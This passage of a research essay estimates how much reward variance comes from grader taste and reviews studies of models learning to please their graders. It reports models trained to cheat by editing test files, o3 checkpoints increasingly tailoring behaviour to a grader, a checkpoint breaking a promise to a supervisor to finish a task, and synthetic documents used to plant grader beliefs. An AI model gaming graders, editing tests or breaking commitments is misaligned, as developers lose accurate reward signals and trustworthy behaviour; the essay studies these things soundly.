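If the other tasks had the same mix of difficulties as the flagged ones, the top submissions would have solved about 83% of them, and m would be 0.37. Differences in difficulty between rows therefore explain very little of the gap, though tasks in the same row can still differ in difficulty.

Aggarwal and Hu's experiment with looser tests gives a second estimate. On average, the top submissions solved about 36 of the 117 flagged tasks, and they would have solved about 44 more if every patch that passed the looser tests were correct. That makes m about 36/80, or 0.45. Subtracting the patches that might have passed only because the tests were weaker reduces the gain to about 23 tasks and raises m to about 36/59, or 0.61.

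The result is not very sensitive to m in this range. With m at 0.61, the Verified figures are 11% and 39%, almost the same as before. A higher m means that fewer correct answers fail, but also that those failures occur in groups where other correct answers pass.

Variation in the same model's choices on the same task matters much more, because a fixed choice creates no variance. The value m is an average over 30 submissions and 117 tasks, so it doesn't measure how often one model's choices vary.

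Fixed choices may be common. Of the 1,331 patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests, 545 (41%) were for tasks that none of the 30 submissions had originally solved.

If a model makes the same choice on every attempt at half of the overspecified tasks, and that choice happens to match on 35% of those, the Verified figures fall from 12% to 6% and from 40% to 24%. If it does so on three quarters of the tasks, they fall to 3% and 14%. When Pu and colleagues removed details from office tasks, about a quarter of the tasks that kept their original goal gave mixed results, which would suggest the 3% and 14% figures. But they chose details that were hard to guess, and more attempts per task would have produced more mixed results.

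The calculation also leaves out weak tests, which add variance that belongs to neither taste nor correctness.

### The shared part of a preference label

Each preference label compares two answers to the same prompt, so all the variance in the labels is within prompts.

Give the label a value of 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. If annotators choose the first answer half the time overall, the variance is 1/4. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer in a particular pair. Their labels for that pair have a variance of p(1 − p), and two annotators chosen at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If d is the average disagreement rate, then the average variance within a pair is d/2. Dividing by 1/4 gives 2d, which is the part due to differences between annotators. The remainder is

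shared part = 1 − 2d

When choices are balanced, chance agreement is 50% and kappa also equals 1 − 2d. In this simple case, kappa is therefore the share of label variance that annotators have in common.

At an agreement rate of 73%, the shared part of the reward variance is 46%, and individual taste and error make up the other 54%. For MultiPref, whose kappa is 0.268, the shared part is about 27%, and individual taste and error make up about 73%. The MultiPref estimate is more approximate because its kappa is weighted, for labels with several levels.

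Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's reliability estimates for HelpSteer2 show how much cleaning can change the estimated agreement between annotators. The reliability of a single helpfulness rating, which is roughly the share of its variance that annotators have in common, was 0.48 across all annotators and 0.78 across the three whose ratings the dataset kept for each answer. A reward model trained on the cleaned ratings would be trained on much less disagreement than actually existed.

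### Separating individual taste from error

The calculation can't divide the remaining 54–73% between individual taste and error. The usual mathematical model of preferences doesn't separate them either. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference, so it treats every disagreement as noise.

Researchers in other areas separate the two with variance-component methods. Several graders rate the same items, each grader rates some items more than once, and a statistical model divides the variance among items, graders, grader-item combinations, and whatever is left. *Machine individuality* (2026) applies this to ten open language models that rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to a sense. Each model gave every rating five times. A model's lasting reaction to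 a particular word shows up in all five ratings, so it can be separated from the random variation between them.

The same design would work for chat preferences if annotators judged each pair at least twice. The only close example, the repeat test with ten people and 75 pairs, is too small to divide the variance with any confidence.

Components from other studies are also hard to reuse, because they often describe a different kind of variance. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models chose for various sentences. The main components were:

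- **Annotator (29.1%):** some annotators gave higher ratings in general.
- **Combination of annotator and sentence (22.9%):** an annotator rated everything for a particular sentence higher or lower than usual.
- **Sentence (7.3%):** some sentences got higher ratings from everyone.
- **Residual (32.6%):** variation that the other components did not explain.

If one annotator graded a whole group of answers to the same sentence, the first three components would affect every answer equally and cancel out. Together they make up 59% of the variance, so most of the disagreement in that study would not affect group-relative training.

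In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three language models to judge the safety of chatbot answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the benchmark's average score, measured as variance, and combinations of judge and item accounted for 16.7%. These shares don't apply to the differences between individual ratings. Strictness that a judge applies equally to every answer would also have no effect on training if the same judge graded the whole group.

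### What style regressions can tell us

The shared part of a label still mixes correctness with shared taste. One way to separate them is to predict preferences from measurable features of the answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this with votes from Chatbot Arena in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, published in 2024. The site normally estimates a strength for each model from its wins and losses. They added style to the calculation:

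P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here β is a model's strength, z measures how the two answers differ in style, γ is the effect of that difference, and σ converts the total into a probability. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives a z of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

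Length had a larger effect than headings, bold text and lists. Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arena later extended the method to emojis and sentiment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

These rankings are good evidence that shared taste affects votes, but they don't show how much of the variance is due to it. The strength β still includes any unmeasured taste, such as a liking for jokes. Correctness may also account for some of the effect of length. Li and colleagues point out, for example, that explaining its reasoning could make an answer both longer and better.

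Model judges may favor long answers more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts what a model judge would prefer if both answers had the same length. With this adjustment, the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's human-voted ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If people had favored long answers as strongly as the judge did, removing the effect of length would probably have lowered the correlation.

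Graders may also give correctness less weight than expected. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. Neither paper estimates a share of variance within a prompt, but both suggest that correctness may not explain most of the agreement among graders.

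### Prompts with no single right answer

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for features without choosing them in advance. They removed most questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, from seven preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network to represent how two answers differ using 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words.

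The team measured how well these features predicted people's choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model that could use anything in the text averaged 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance.

If the scores are normally distributed, the features' 0.672 corresponds to about 9% of the variance in labels and the reward model's 0.766 to about 21%. By this rough conversion, the features explain a little over 40% of the variance that the reward model explains, not two thirds.

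The published effects of single features can be converted similarly. In the table below, the change in win rate is the difference between pairs where the first answer has more of the feature and pairs where the second does, after adjusting for length. The last column is approximated from the other two.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature | Share of label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
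| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% | 1.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% | 1.5% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% | 1.5% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% | 0.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking for clarification | +7 points | 24% | 0.1% |

Even a preference that changes the win rate by 19 points explains under 2% of the variance, because most votes depend on other things. A model that learned only to add headings and lists would therefore gain only a small fraction of the shared part of the reward, and would need to learn many similar preferences to gain most of it.

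Movva and colleagues removed most questions with right answers, so correctness can't explain much of the shared part in these data. But some of their features describe whether an answer gives concrete information or practical steps, and an answer without these may have failed to do what the user asked. Counting everything except factual correctness as taste would therefore overstate the role of taste.

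### How closely reward models follow human ratings

For group-relative training, the most useful measurement is how much a reward model's scores differ among answers to the same prompt, and why. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski come closest to measuring this. They used HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Together, the five ratings explained 31–42% of the within-prompt variance in scores, depending on the reward model.

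Correctness alone can't explain more of the variance than the five ratings do together, so these figures are an upper limit on the share explained by correctness as the annotators rated it. The true limit is probably higher because rating errors hide part of the relationship. The average of three helpfulness ratings has a reliability of about 0.73, and dividing by this as a rough correction raises the limit to 42–58%. That leaves 42–58% of the variance unexplained, compared with 58–69% without the correction.

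Results for HelpSteer, an older dataset with one annotator per answer, cover a wider range. The five ratings explained between 23% and 46% of the within-prompt variance. The two highest figures came from reward models trained on HelpSteer's ratings, so they may not be typical of reward models generally.

Length doesn't account for most of the remainder. On HelpSteer, it explained at most about 12% of the within-prompt variance for any of the six models. On HelpSteer2, it explained none of the variance for one model, 10% for another, and between 18% and 39% for a third, allowing for the margin of error. Measuring only length would therefore suggest that some reward models have a strong taste and others have none.

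Most of the unexplained part is not random either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded the prompts, the six models' scores had reliabilities of 0.95 to 0.99. Even if all the variation from rewording fell within prompts, it would account for at most about a tenth of the within-prompt variance. Reward models therefore respond consistently to something the annotators' ratings don't capture.

Some of this is probably taste. *From Lists to Emojis* describes preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis, none of which HelpSteer2's annotators rated separately. But a reward model may also consistently score confident wrong answers as if they were right, and the regression can't distinguish that exploitable error from taste.

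Taste's share of reward variance also depends on how often the model in training is correct, as it does for tests. Suppose a reward model adds a fixed bonus for correctness to a taste score that varies independently. If correctness and taste contribute equally to the variance when half the answers are correct, taste accounts for 74% of it when 90% are correct and 93% when 98% are. HelpSteer2's answers came from a range of sources, so a strong model's answers to the same prompts might differ less in correctness and more in style.

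### Ranges for each kind of task

Estimating shared taste in human labels requires multiplying the shared part of the label variance by the fraction of it that doesn't come from correctness. Nobody has measured that fraction. As a crude substitute, HelpSteer3-Preference reports that about 49% of annotators' justifications mentioned correctness, rising to 62% for science and technology. Those figures put shared taste at between 10% and 23% of the label variance. The justifications could easily mislead, since an annotator may mention correctness even when length decided the choice.

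| Task and grader | Share of within-prompt variance | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tests, half of answers correct | 3–12% from unstated details | How often the model varies its choice on the same task |
| Coding tests, 90% of answers correct | 14–40% from unstated details | The same |
| Individual human labels, mixed prompts | 10–23% from shared taste, and 54–73% from individual taste and error | How much of the shared part is correctness |
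| Reward model, mixed prompts | 40–70% from taste or the reward model's mistakes | Whether the unexplained variance is really taste |
| Reward model, prompts with no single right answer | More than half, possibly nearly all, from taste | Whether being concrete or practical counts as taste |

The ranges for tests assume that 23% of tasks are overspecified, so a developer with fewer overspecified tasks would have lower figures. If a model always made the same choice on each task, the share would be zero however many tests were unfair. The equivalent uncertainty for reward models is harder to remove, because that would require checking the correctness of answers that people already find difficult to judge.

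## Whether models in training learn what the grader prefers

A model may gain nothing by studying its grader, even if much of the variance in reward comes from matching the grader's taste. A model that only tries to work out what the requester wants must also decide what the request leaves unstated, and it may decide the same way. Which model scores higher depends on where the unstated choice comes from.

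### Convention, individual taste and the grader's peculiarities

In the sorting task, the test expects tied records to stay in their original order. Python's built-in sort does this, and many programmers would expect it. A model that chooses the most helpful order would probably choose this one, and so would a model that predicts what the test checks. Both score higher than a model that picks at random, but neither outscores the other. The same is probably true of many shared preferences, since models often follow common formatting conventions that the prompt doesn't mention.

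Other choices, such as whether to comment every line of code, depend on who is grading. If the prompt gives no clue about the grader, thinking about them doesn't help. Personalised reward models can predict an annotator's preferences on such choices a little better, but only because they see the annotator's earlier choices.

A model can score higher by learning a preference that is peculiar to the grader. For example, a laboratory's rubric might reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, even though users don't care whether the code uses them or a loop. A model that has learned the rubric can earn the extra points with perfectly good code, while a model guided only by what users want has no basis for choosing between the two styles.

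### When a habit works just as well

A model may not need to think about the grader to produce what it prefers. If answers with list comprehensions score slightly higher, training can make the model use them habitually. A model that only tries to help would then earn the same points as one that had worked out the rubric. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that this can happen, citing Alex Turner's point that a model can consistently earn high reward without having any concept of reward.

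The main reply is that training involves many different graders. Højmark and colleagues, citing Carlsmith among others, argue that tracking what the grader prefers works under almost any reward function, so reinforcement learning across many environments should favour it. This strategy is usually called training-gaming, which means tailoring behaviour to the training process to score well.

As an invented example, suppose half of all environments reward comprehensions and half reward loops. A model that always writes the same one matches the grader half the time. A model could learn which one each familiar environment rewards, but in a new environment it would still match only half the time. If another model could infer a new grader's preference from clues with 70% accuracy, it would match that grader 20 percentage points more often.

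This advantage requires clues that a helpful model wouldn't use. For example, if the existing code uses loops throughout, both models have a reason to write another loop. Clues about how such tasks are usually graded are more likely to make the models act differently. GPT-5.2's guess at the `edit_only` parameter in Django came partly from such reasoning and partly from its memory of the real change.

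Højmark and colleagues expect training to push against the intended behaviour if the grader's judgement differs from what the developer wants. They don't claim that reward-seekers must score higher than models that share their developers' intentions.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models act on beliefs about their graders by changing those beliefs. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and forum threads, set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards list comprehensions. They used training because a capable model might disbelieve the same claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on that information, so the models had no examples of the behaviour to imitate.

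The first version of the experiment failed because the team gave each model documents about only one party's preference, and models trained to please somebody else adopted that preference too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

The researchers call this belief transfer and treat it as a flaw in the measurement. It is also a reason to doubt that models earn more reward by studying the grader. If a model knows what the grader prefers and has no evidence that users want something else, it may reasonably treat the grader's preferences as a guide to what users want. A helpful model would then earn the same reward as a reward-seeker with the same information.

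The final version sets two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while a second copy learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues define the result as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a style, ¬f is its alternative, G is the grader, and D is the other party. The subscripts show which style each is said to prefer. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties' preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap.

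For most comparisons, the team converts each rate p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting, because the rate of a style already used almost always or almost never can't move much. On this scale, the gap between 99% and 90% (2.4) is larger than the gap between 80% and 40% (1.8).

They tested three style choices:

- list comprehensions or explicit loops
- double or single quotation marks
- catching errors and continuing, or letting the program stop

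The experiment set the grader against the worldwide community of people who code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and the fictional EU law. The law served as a control because it has little relevance to a coding model.

The neutral styles make this a test of whether a model learns the grader's taste. A program runs the same with either kind of quotation mark, so a model that adopts the kind the grader prefers isn't cheating or fixing a mistake. Error handling is a less neutral example because it changes what the program does when something goes wrong.

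### The gap over an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three opposing parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 100% in each case. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, though the one between users and EU law probably grew too (98% probability). The later checkpoints were therefore not just more responsive to every authority in the documents.

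The increase was clear on short Python tasks but less certain on 133 programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, where the probability of an increase was 60–81%, depending on the opponent. Those exercises are probably closer to ordinary coding work than most of the other evaluations. Ten of the 14 evaluations set the coding within an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report. The team added these partly because it expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading, so the average may overstate the effect on routine tasks.

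Later checkpoints also mentioned the invented documents more often. Among the longest stretches of reasoning on those ten tasks, the share that mentioned a party and a style from the documents rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap might have grown because later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents when they were relevant. When the team kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on each of the ten tasks, so the comparison uses an unusual subset.

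The researchers then studied honesty instead of style. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Broke the promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. These results suggest that the sensitivity seen with quotation marks extends to more serious choices. They don't help estimate the reward available from ambiguous tasks, because breaking a promise isn't a matter of taste.

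### Checks on models with known aims

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified which party a version had been trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the grader led users by 81 points on comprehensions.

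The results were less convincing for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three evaluations when users' and the grader's preferences conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. Because a model trained to please users can still show a small gap in the grader's favour, changes between checkpoints are more informative than the size of any single gap.

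A second check used versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both versions had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On comprehensions, the average grader gap was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original.

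The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so learning to exploit tests seems to have made these models more responsive even to a grader's harmless preferences. This also makes the o3 result harder to interpret. If some of o3's training environments had exploitable tests, o3 could have learned to follow the grader by exploiting them, and ambiguity may have contributed little. Training the same model on ambiguous tasks with and without exploits would help separate the two causes.

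### Objections to the experiment

One objection is that the models lacked safety training, which would normally teach them to give more weight to what users and developers want. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* offers some support for this objection. It tested o3 checkpoints on prompts that ask for one kind of number while a hint suggests that another kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than both the early checkpoint and the released o3. The discussion under the post does not settle to what extent safety training removed the tendency rather than just hiding it.

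The unmodified gpt-oss-120b is a released model and still favoured the grader, so safety training doesn't necessarily eliminate the gap. The objection is also weaker if the question is what reinforcement learning rewards, because a tendency that safety training later suppresses could still have earned reward.

Another objection is that the invented preferences are odd. In one document, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treats double quotation marks as reflecting the company's core values. It is easier to believe that an automatic grader checks quotation marks than that a chief executive cares about them. If a model discounted the less believable claim, it would appear to side with the grader. The gap could grow during training as the model learned more about what graders usually check.

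The researchers tested this by asking an early and a late checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents were. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all four parties and showed no sign of a growing advantage for the grader. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect what it learned in training. They also suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is obviously relevant to coding style, but haven't run that test.

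The researchers supplied the grader's preference, which is the most important limitation for the three-case argument. The experiment shows that a model may use such knowledge once it has it, but it doesn't test whether a model can discover a grader's preference during training, or whether doing so earns more reward than an ordinary habit would. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks.

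The experiment helps distinguish habit from inference. A model with a fixed habit of writing comprehensions would keep writing them whatever it learned about the grader. The late o3 checkpoint changed its style when its beliefs about the grader changed, so at least part of its behaviour was not a fixed habit.

### Models that think about graders during training

Other evidence comes from what models write or represent internally while working. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. These rates probably don't apply to ordinary training, because the evaluations deliberately presented conflicts or clues about grading.

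Højmark and colleagues also cite several findings from Anthropic. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

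A model can recognise that someone will grade its work without changing what it does, so the 5% doesn't estimate how often the model seeks reward. The figure could also understate grader awareness, because it leaves out episodes in which the model wrote about its grader, and the monitor may miss some cases.

Anthropic's tests on a later model come closer to showing that grader awareness affects reward. In coding environments where the grader was at high risk of exploitation, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded (system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 2026). The model then showed less of three behaviours that Anthropic believed its graders encouraged, and its reward for behaviour fell.

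Most of the changes were superficial, affecting style or presentation, and some were not obviously desirable. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in bad behaviour. These results are what one would expect if the model had learned some of its graders' tastes and used its awareness of being graded to decide when to apply them. In one respect they are more direct evidence than the o3 experiment, because the model learned these preferences in its own training rather than from invented documents.

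Suppressing a representation can disturb other processes, though, so the fall in reward may not be due only to lost knowledge of the grader. Anthropic also found that making the training environments look more like real use substantially changed some of the same coding behaviours. The change reduced grader awareness modestly at most, so the model was also responding to something else in the environments. Habits tied to familiar-looking training tasks could produce this pattern without any reasoning about what the grader rewards.
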